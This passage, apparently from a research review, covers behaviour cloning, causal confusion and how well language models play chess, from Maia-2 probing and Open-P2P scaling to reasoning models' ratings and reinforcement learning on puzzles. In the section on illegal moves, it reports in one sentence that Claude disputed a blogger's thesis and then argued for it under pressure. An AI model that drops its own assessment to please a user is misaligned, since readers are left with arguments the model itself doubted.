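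Whether more data would fix such a policy depends on how accurate the shortcut is. In the expert's flights, each command was within about 0.02 metres per second of the previous one, so copying the previous command left almost no error for further training to correct. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot system where copying an input reproduces part of the target exactly, and concludes that no amount of data would stop the copying. It also argues that each known case has needed its own fix, apart from the resource-intensive option of consulting an expert during training, as DAgger does.

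### What the counterpart is in game text

A chess model gains almost nothing by copying a player's last move. After a knight goes to f3, the same player can't normally play Nf3 again on the next turn, so training penalises the habit of repeating the last action, which made the drone fail. The usual remedy for copying is to hide the past from the model, but a model that reads only moves can't work out the position without all of them.

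Copying over a longer interval is more plausible. A king can shuffle from g1 to h1 and back for several turns, and repeating the move from two turns earlier is then both legal and a good prediction. A model that continued the pattern in a winning position would turn a likely win into a draw by repetition. Text models can copy in this way. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small language models that call software tools. The models never ranked a particular wrong call first before they were shown it failing, but afterwards it was their most probable next step on a large fraction of the test items.

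In chess, the closest match to the brake light is the model's own blunder. The model can mistake it for evidence of a weak player, an example of what Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. This can lead to more blunders, much as braking turns on the light and the light prompts more braking. But a blunder is evidence about how strong a human player is, whereas the brake light gives a driver no reason to brake.

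Karvonen's skill-vector experiment suggests that this happens in practice. In the same networks, probes detect the player's skill best at the final layer and the board at an earlier one. Karvonen therefore suggests that the network works out the board and some candidate moves while separately estimating skill, and that this estimate then affects which move it selects.

Results from Maia-2, a predecessor of Maia-3 that receives the board and the players' ratings directly, are consistent with this. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when the stated ratings are low but finds the best move when they are high. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the stated rating, so the network still represented the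 threats it failed to deal with.

They then retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into move probabilities, using the best moves as targets. In new positions with stated ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The figure is high partly because Maia-2 could already solve all the selected positions at high ratings, and because the new layers had trained on the right answers. A second test, which involved no retraining on moves, is less open to this objection. Strengthening internal features linked to the relevant concept raised the share to 42.7%, while strengthening random features gave 16.3%.

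If a text model infers from a blunder that a player is weak, and uses that inference as Maia-2 uses a stated rating, the blunder would change the moves the model predicts but not its internal representation of the position. A researcher could test this by running the same probes on the same position, reached once through good play and once through bad play.

### Open-P2P and the case for scale

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) give the most optimistic account of causal confusion in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. Their project, Open-P2P, released more than 8,300 hours of play by experienced players of over 40 games, mostly 3D, with about 600 million pairs of screen images and keyboard or mouse actions. They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters to play in real time on a consumer graphics card.

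The models receive their own previous actions as input along with the screen, which makes them prone to copying those actions. Yue and colleagues kept the action history because it made play look more human. People usually hold a key for a while after pressing it, and models without the history were worse at that. The team saw pronounced copying when it had little data, or when the main network predicted every part of an action directly. Having a small second network predict the details of each action reduced the copying, as did adding data.

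To measure how much a model relies on the screen, they defined a causality score:

1. Take a recorded sequence of images and actions and divide it into ten equal parts.
2. Replace each image, with probability one half, by an image from a different scene of the same game. Leave the actions alone.
3. At the end of each part, compare the model's predicted action probabilities with and without the replacements.
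4. Add up the differences over a batch of 32 sequences.

In symbols,

score = Σ KL( f(o, a) ‖ f(õ, a) ),

where f gives the model's action probabilities, o is the original images, õ the altered ones, a the unchanged actions, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A model that only copied earlier actions would score zero.

The score rose with model size and with the amount of data, except when the data were very limited (30 million frames). It also kept rising with longer training, even after the model began to overfit. Yue and colleagues conclude that scaling up both model and data may be a practical way to address causal confusion.

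Their score supports the narrower conclusion that larger models trained on more data rely more on the screen image. It can't show whether they rely on the right parts of it. In the original example, the brake light is part of the image, so a network that braked only for the light could score well. A network that recognised memorised scenes could also score well, which may be why the score keeps rising during overfitting.

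A toy version of the brake-light problem does separate the light from the true cause. The network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on a moment ago, and three inputs of random noise. Its score is

c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on).

Deeper networks learned faster to brake for the obstacle and ignore the light, while a purely linear network made no progress, although a linear rule would solve the task. The toy task is a favourable case because its expert brakes whenever there is an obstacle, so the obstacle predicts braking perfectly and the light only fairly well. Further training therefore rewards the network for preferring the obstacle. The drone's case was less favourable because its shortcut predicted almost as well as the true cause.

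#### Offline loss and live play

For the largest model, Yue and colleagues fitted the test loss as

L(D) = 1.111 + (17 / D)^0.234,

where D is the number of training frames. Halving the part above 1.111 would take about 19 times as much data. The loss is the perplexity of the keyboard predictions, and a value of 1.11 corresponds to giving the right key a probability of roughly 90%. That is probably less impressive than it sounds, because held keys are so easy to predict.

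Live play improved less regularly. Human judges watched videos from DOOM and Quake without knowing which model was playing, and counted faults such as walking into walls, missing targets and standing idle. The second column below averages the published scores for 18 runs per model. The other two columns come from simple test games the researchers built.

| Model size | Faults per 100 seconds | Seconds per hovercraft lap | Shooting score |
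|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 6.7 | 41.1 | 25.3 |
| 300 million | 6.4 | 41.7 | 25.1 |
| 600 million | 4.8 | 38.1 | 26.5 |
| 1.2 billion | 4.2 | 36.8 | 26.6 |

The larger models made fewer mistakes, but the differences in the two test games were no larger than the variation between runs. Yue and colleagues describe their best model as competitive with human players, but these evaluations compare the models only with one another.

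A 600-million-parameter model first trained on about ten times as much video, with actions predicted by another network, had a substantially lower test loss than the ordinary 600-million-parameter model. But judges did not significantly prefer its play, and it did about as well in the two test games.

Another part of the gap came from image processing. The training videos had gone through lossy compression, while the live images had not, and the training and playing programs used different functions to shrink each image. People couldn't see the differences, but they changed the model's outputs enough that it played poorly despite excellent offline results. Using the same resizing function in both programs helped, and so did randomly distorting the training images.

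Yue and colleagues dealt with unfamiliar situations by adding human corrections to the training data. A trained model played while a person watched. When the model got stuck or behaved strangely, the person took over, brought it back to a sensible situation and returned control. Training used only the person's actions from these sessions. The corrections made up less than 1% of the data, and the paper gives no results for a model trained without them, so their effect is unknown.

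### Video without recorded actions

In 2022, Baker and colleagues showed how to apply behaviour cloning to video without a record of the player's inputs. They paid people to play Minecraft while software logged their keys and mouse, and used 1,962 hours of this to train a network to predict the action at each moment of a video. The network can use later frames as well as earlier ones, which makes predicting an action much easier than choosing one. If a block breaks in the next frame, for example, the player was probably attacking it. The network predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly. Baker and colleagues used it to label about 70,000 hours of web video, then trained a policy on the labelled video by ordinary behaviour cloning.

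The policy learned to chop trees, swim and hunt, but it made an average of only 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, against 5.44 for skilled people. After further cloning on early-game videos, followed by reinforcement learning, the model made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. Reinforcement learning from scratch earned almost no reward, so the cloned policy was a much better starting point, even though it played poorly itself.

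Magne and colleagues read players' actions directly from video. Some players show a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. A program located these pictures in 71,000 hours of video and read off the buttons and joystick positions. On test recordings with known inputs, it got 96% of button frames right, and its joystick readings had an R² of 0.84 against the true positions. Filtering left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games.

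Magne and colleagues masked the controller picture in every video because it shows the action that the model has to predict, and the model could have copied the action from it. They also discarded stretches in which the player did little, because a model trained on everything predicted "do nothing" too often.

The resulting model, NitroGen, takes a single image as input and predicts the next 16 actions. Giving it more than one past frame did not help. It completed a fair share of 30 tasks in ten games without task-specific training, and did about as well in randomly generated levels as in fixed ones that it might have memorised.

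NitroGen tests transfer on two games. For each, it leaves the game out of the training data, then trains the model briefly on that game and compares it with an identical network trained from scratch. Task completion improved by an average of 10% in a dungeon game seen from above and 25% in a 3D action game. With only 30 hours of data in the 3D game, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks specific to the game. These gains are relative, so a 52% improvement would raise a completion rate of 40% to about 61%.

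NitroGen seems to have learned skills that many action games share, but it reacts only to the current screen, and Magne and colleagues say that it can't plan far ahead. Its results are therefore weak evidence about chess, where many good moves make sense only because of what follows.

### Small errors in continuous actions

A robot's commands are numbers on a continuous scale, so a clone is nearly always slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small errors can grow exponentially, even in a system that looks easy to control. In their main construction, a learner can bring its error on the expert's own trajectories down to about ε. When it then acts for H steps, its error is at least a constant times

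min(1.05^H × ε, a fixed cap).

After 100 steps the factor 1.05^H is about 130, and after 200 it is about 17,000. A robot that receives 50 commands a second takes 200 steps in four seconds. The 1.05 comes from the constructed example, so it isn't an estimate of the growth rate for a real robot.

The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The expert and the physical system are smooth and deterministic.
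- The system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away quickly, both without any control and with the expert in control.
- The learner sees only demonstrations and doesn't know exactly how the system responds to commands.
- The learned policy is simple too. It varies smoothly, looks only at the current state, and adds at most a fixed kind of random noise.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations don't reveal which system the learner faces, so it may imitate the wrong expert.

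Relaxing the conditions on the learned policy can avoid the problem in this construction. The policy can commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) or use randomness that depends on the state, as the diffusion models popular in robotics do. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help if the expert keeps the system stable. If the system itself may be unstable, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for any method that learns only from demonstrations.

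Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, found a similar pattern in simulated robot arms. They wrote programs that imitate the smooth, varied movements of human demonstrators, and used them to generate new demonstrations throughout training, so data never ran short. Policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did much better. Compounding error explains only part of this difference, since a policy that chose one action at a time but was given a slightly outdated state also did well. Human-like movements follow a plan that the current state doesn't reveal, and both changes may help a policy capture more of that plan.

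This kind of drift doesn't occur with chess moves. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the milder error bounds from the theory of imitation learning require a clone to match the expert's action exactly with high probability. A model can do this for a chess move, but in general not for a continuous command, which can come arbitrarily close to the expert's without ever being equal. If a model gives Nf3 a probability of 90% where the expert always plays it, then at a low temperature the model plays exactly that move and the error disappears. But a wrong chess move is never just slightly wrong, and the opponent may not allow a correction.

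### Which lessons carry over to game text

The warning about offline scores also applies to models trained on game records. Park and Levine's arm policies often kept improving while their error on unseen demonstrations rose. Adding history lowered the error but made performance worse, even with unlimited data. A better guide was how much the policy's actions differed from the demonstrator program's in situations the policy had reached by itself. Chess researchers can do the same with little effort by letting a model play and using Stockfish to evaluate its moves in the positions it reaches, though this measures the quality of the moves rather than how closely the model imitates people. Chess tests that compare two routes to the same position are the counterpart of the drone's swap test.

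Game records have no direct equivalent of compressed images or misread joysticks, because a move in a text file is exact. The format of the text can still differ between training and play, which matters because models can be sensitive to small changes in the prompt, as ChessGPT was. As with the resizing function, the precaution is to give the model text in exactly the form it saw during training. Result tags and engine comments should be removed from the training text, as Magne and colleagues did with the controller picture, at least when the goal is a model that plays without them.

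Scale may help less with inferred weakness than it did with copying in Open-P2P. In Open-P2P, the screen contained information that the previous actions lacked, so a model with more data could improve its predictions by using the screen. In game records, a player's past blunders help to predict the next move even for a model that reads the board perfectly, and training on more games should make the model better at using them. To stop the model from treating its own blunders as evidence of a weak player, researchers would have to change something else. For example, they could state the desired rating in the text and train the model to rely on it, or add a strong player's corrections in positions produced by the model's blunders.

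## General-purpose language models at the chessboard

General-purpose language models have usually read chess games mixed in with web pages, books and code. Their play is weaker evidence about what game records teach, because companies seldom publish what is in their training data. Most have also had further training to hold conversations, and many newer ones write out long reasoning before they answer. Any of these could be the reason a model plays well.

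### A text-completion model that could play

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues whatever text it receives instead of taking turns in a chat. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave it a PGN header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, followed by the moves so far, and took its continuation as the next move. The model played at least a few thousand moves, none of them illegal, and beat Carlini, a casual player. GPT-4, a chat model, couldn't get through a game against Carlini without making a few illegal moves.

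A larger experiment, *Debunking the Chessboard*, put GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's chess rating at about 1750. It also found that 70 of the model's 439 ordinary games against Stockfish, or 16%, ended in illegal output. Most of that output wasn't a chess move, so the result conflicts with Carlini less than it seems to.

| What the model wrote | Games |
|---|---|
| "1-0", or the start of it | 53 |
| A pawn promotion without the new piece, such as "gxh8=" | 6 |
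| The start of a comment | 5 |
| An illegal move | 6 |

If the games averaged forty moves, six illegal moves amount to about one in 3,000, which is compatible with Carlini's result.

"1-0" means that White has won. The model was playing Black in all but one of these games, and Stockfish judged Black to be clearly lost in 44 of the 48 the experimenter analysed. Ending the game this way could be read as resignation, but the headers may also have prompted it. Both headers in the experiment gave the result as 1-0, so when the model played Black, it was continuing the record of a game that Black loses. This may have weakened its play as well.

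Carlini found other signs that the model was imitating game records rather than choosing moves likely to win. In a joke opening called the Bongcloud, White brings the king out on the second move. The model replied by bringing out its own king, which is one of the worst moves available, but people often play it to join in the joke.

Carlini also took puzzle positions from real games and used a program to find bizarre but legal move sequences leading to the same positions. The model solved only about half as many puzzles after the bizarre sequences. The test can't show whether the model inferred that the players were weak, as Karvonen's smaller network seems to do, or failed to track the position.

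### Why the chat models did worse

A year later, a blogger called Dynomight tested a range of language models against a weak Stockfish and found that nearly all of them played terribly, except GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Rauno, in *Rauno's Shortform*, lists four explanations that Dynomight considered. They make different predictions:

- **Chat training destroys the ability.** Large models should play well before chat training and badly after it. Dynomight found a much smaller gap of this kind outside OpenAI's models, so this can't be the whole explanation.
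- **GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct saw more chess games.** Other models with plenty of good games in their data should also play well, at least with a suitable prompt. Models without them should play badly with any prompt.
- **Its architecture suits chess.** Models with different architectures should still differ after training on the same games. Yuan and Søgaard's Othello results count against a large effect, since all seven of their models learned the rules.
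- **Other kinds of text compete with chess.** The share of chess in the data should matter as well as the amount, so adding unrelated text to a fixed set of games should make a model play worse.

Willison (2024) quotes a December 2023 paper in which OpenAI reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, but only games by players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI had therefore selected its demonstrators, much as a researcher would for behaviour cloning. It is only a reasonable guess that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on similar data.

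It also complicates the data explanation, because GPT-4 was trained on these games and still made illegal moves in conversation. Either its chat training or the chat format must have kept it from using what it had learned.

Several experiments suggest that prompt format strongly affects how well these models play. *Debunking the Chessboard* concluded that chat training makes GPT models worse at chess, but it sent the chat models every move, including their own, as a separate user message. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct received an ordinary game record, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of format.

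*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that an early ChatGPT could play legally for about 30 moves, at a rating of around 1000, but only if the user repeated the whole game at every turn. Dynomight later got much better play from GPT-4o by including a few worked examples in the prompt and having the model write out all the earlier moves before its new one. Writing out the moves puts a continuous game record directly before the new move.

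*Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* describes fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo on chess in two formats. One presented the game so far as a single block of moves, and the other split the same moves between alternating user and assistant messages. The model played much better with the single block, even though both formats contained the same information and each version was fine-tuned on the format it was tested in.

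The best explanation is that a model needs to have been trained on many game records, but how well it plays also depends on how closely the prompt resembles them. ChessGPT-Base was just as sensitive to the prompt's format.

Chat models given the same prompts also differed widely. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), GPT-4o solved 50.1% of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-4 solved 19.5% and Claude 3 Opus solved 7.2%. Illegal moves made up 12.7%, 18.3% and 46.4% of their attempts, respectively. Differences in training data, model size or later training could each produce such a gap.

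### Models that reason before they move

*Can a Large Language Model play chess?* describes a test called LLM Chess, which began in 2024 by matching models against an opponent that moved at random. A model could retrieve the board and a list of legal moves, but not the history of the game. No model in the first round won a game, and many games reached the 200-move limit.

Models trained to reason at length did better. In September 2025, Saplin reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that the newest ones, such as GPT-5, could beat an average player on chess.com. But in *LLM Chess* (2025), the paper on the benchmark, only the most powerful reasoning models consistently beat the random player, and OpenAI's o3 was rated just 758 at its low reasoning setting.

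The same model did far better in Kaggle Game Arena, where language models play each other using text alone, with no tools and no check on their moves. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 in August 2025, ahead of Grok 4 at 1395. The Spectator called the play in the accompanying exhibition "woeful", but noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification. Kelly's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) reports that by February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation.

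The QUEEN paper of October 2026 reports the highest ratings. Bhaskar and colleagues tested three general-purpose models at high reasoning effort and rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and GPT-5.6 Luna at 1822. On 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini avoided a serious mistake 89.0% of the time and Sol 86.8%.

These ratings could easily be off by 100 points in either direction, and the gap between Gemini and Sol could be due to chance. Each model played only 32 games, partly because a single game with Sol often cost more than $15. The eight opponents were rated from 1978 to 2865, so a rating of 2201 corresponds to scoring about 10 of 32 possible points.

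The same Gemini model scores much lower on other tests. In April 2026 it was rated 1869, first among 265 models in the reasoning category of the AI Chess Leaderboard (Doroshenko, 2026, in *AI Benchmark Digest*). Its rating on the ChessBench benchmark is 1149, according to a July 2026 write-up (*ChessBench*, 2026).

| Model | Test | Known conditions | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Kaggle Game Arena | text only, no tools, no move checking | 1686 |
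| o3 | LLM Chess | low reasoning effort, board and legal moves on request | 758 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bhaskar and colleagues | high reasoning effort, engines rated 1978 to 2865 | 2201 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AI Chess Leaderboard | reasoning category | 1869 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ChessBench | illegal moves forfeit games | 1149 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the rating scales. Bhaskar and colleagues tied theirs to Lichess, and LLM Chess ties its own to chess.com. But two rating scales for human players are unlikely to differ by 1,000 points, so the conditions of play must matter too.

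### What an illegal move costs

The ChessBench write-up argues that language models play badly because they don't keep an adequate internal model of the board. Claude wrote it for a blogger, and jonathan (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, says that Claude disputed the claim at first and argued for it only under pressure. The main evidence is a score called coherence:

coherence = (share of moves that are legal) × (share of games without an illegal move).

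Gemini 3.1 Pro has a coherence of 0.810, so it makes an illegal move in at most 19% of its games. If every such game counts as a loss, a model that forfeits 19% of its games can't score more than 81%. Under the Elo formula, that limits its rating to about 250 points above its average opponent's, however well it plays the other games. Forfeits could therefore hide most of a model's strength when its opponents are weak. They would lower its score less against engines like those in the QUEEN paper, because the model would have lost many of the forfeited games anyway.

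Allowing retries also has a large effect on how many games a model completes. Suppose a model makes a legal move 99% of the time and must make forty moves to finish a game. If the first illegal move loses, it completes only 67% of its games. If it gets one retry per move, and its errors are independent, it completes 99.6%. LLM Chess is lenient, since a model loses only if it makes three mistakes while choosing a single move.

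The write-up's figures don't fit its explanation well. GPT-5.4 has the highest coherence, 0.915, but its rating is 1029, which is 120 points below Gemini's. Keeping moves legal can't be the only thing that separates the stronger models from the weaker ones.

The write-up's most striking result is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its legal-move rate from 8% to 73%. The write-up presents this as the decisive test of its thesis, but acknowledges that the list might help with working out legal moves rather than with tracking the board. The remaining 27% is a bigger problem, because picking a move from a list requires no knowledge of the board. Those failures probably have some other cause, such as answers in the wrong format or answers that ran out of space, which could also account for some of the failures without the list.

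An outside audit of Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) found that several versions of Claude often used up their token budget without submitting a move. The second version of the test, released in October 2026, prompts a model to continue if its answer is cut off.

The write-up also attributes the deficit to the models' architecture, on the grounds that they have seen more chess than any human could study. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is a good counterexample. It is also a transformer, and when given only a list of moves, it ended just six of 439 games with an illegal move.

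Tests that give the model the board position can still provide evidence about how it chooses moves. Epoch AI's test gives each position only as a FEN string. To create the positions, a program plays six random moves for each side, lets a weakened Stockfish continue, and keeps positions with a single best move that the weakened Stockfish missed. It discards most positions where that move simply wins material. Recalling moves or playing the obvious one is therefore almost useless.

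In December 2025, no frontier model solved as many as 40% of these puzzles. Five human players, most rated between 1700 and 2400, each tried a sample of 20 and solved between 40% and 75%. The sample was slightly harder than the full set, so all five players did better than the models. The gap suggests that reasoning models were still weak at choosing moves by their consequences in unfamiliar positions, even though some could already beat ordinary players in complete games.

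### Reinforcement learning on top of text

Reasoning models get much of their skill in mathematics from reinforcement learning. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used it to train three small open models on chess, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Each prompt contained a puzzle position in FEN and the legal moves. The model wrote out its reasoning and then chose a move.

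Their method, called GRPO, samples eight answers to the same prompt. It makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Hwang and colleagues compared two rewards:

- **Sparse:** 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for any other move.
- **Dense:** the chance of winning after the move, as estimated by the action-value network that Ruoss and colleagues built.

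If all eight answers are wrong, the sparse reward gives them the same score, and the model learns nothing about which moves are better. A model picking at random from thirty legal moves would get all eight wrong about three-quarters of the time. The dense reward can still score a decent move higher than a blunder in these cases.

The dense reward usually worked better, and the sparse one failed completely for two of the three models. Reinforcement learning with the dense reward also beat supervised training on the correct moves. But every model levelled off at solving about 25% to 30% of puzzles, while chess models rated around 1800 solved 66.5%.

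Hwang and colleagues argue that pretraining set this limit, because the models had never learned enough chess for rewards to build on. They offer several pieces of evidence:

- Before reinforcement learning, they trained two of the models on 1,000 examples of o3's chess reasoning. The models then wrote fuller analyses, but neither got past the plateau, and Llama did worse than before.
- None of the original models, with or without instruction tuning, could update a FEN string correctly after one to five moves. All six scored 0%.
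- The instruction-tuned versions chose the better of two moves only 52% to 54% of the time, barely above chance.
- Without the list of legal moves, reinforcement learning taught the models nothing useful.

The notation experiments fit this account. The models learned much better with standard move notation, such as Nf3, than with a format that gives only the start and end squares, such as g1f3. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the standard notation is far more common in pretraining text. Replacing the FEN string with the full list of moves made little difference, as one would expect from models that could use neither very well.

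This evidence shows that the models knew little chess, but not that their ignorance caused the plateau. All six scored zero on the board test, so their scores can't be used to test whether models that track the board better also gain more from rewards. Training was also short, lasting 150 steps of 128 positions each, or a single pass through about 19,200 positions.

Later work mostly supports their conclusion. C1, Tang and colleagues' puzzle-solving model, scored above 30%, though on different puzzles, and most of its improvement came from supervised training before reinforcement learning. *ChessArena* (2025) describes training in the same order, first on recorded games and chess conversations from the ChessGPT data, then with GRPO.

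Training on game records can give a general-purpose language model the chess knowledge it lacks. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model called ChessLLM on complete games, without reinforcement learning, and reported a rating of 1788 against Stockfish. Hwang and colleagues, who put ChessLLM's training data at 20 billion tokens, warn that training on so much FEN text can make a model answer ordinary questions in fragments of chess notation.

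Frontier reasoning models play far better than the models Hwang and colleagues trained, but this doesn't show whether pretraining sets the limit, because their developers may have given them more chess text, more reinforcement learning or both. A controlled test would start with two copies of a small model, train one of them further on game records, and then train both with the same rewards. If Hwang and colleagues are right, the copy trained on game records should go well beyond 30%, while the other should stop improving where their models did.
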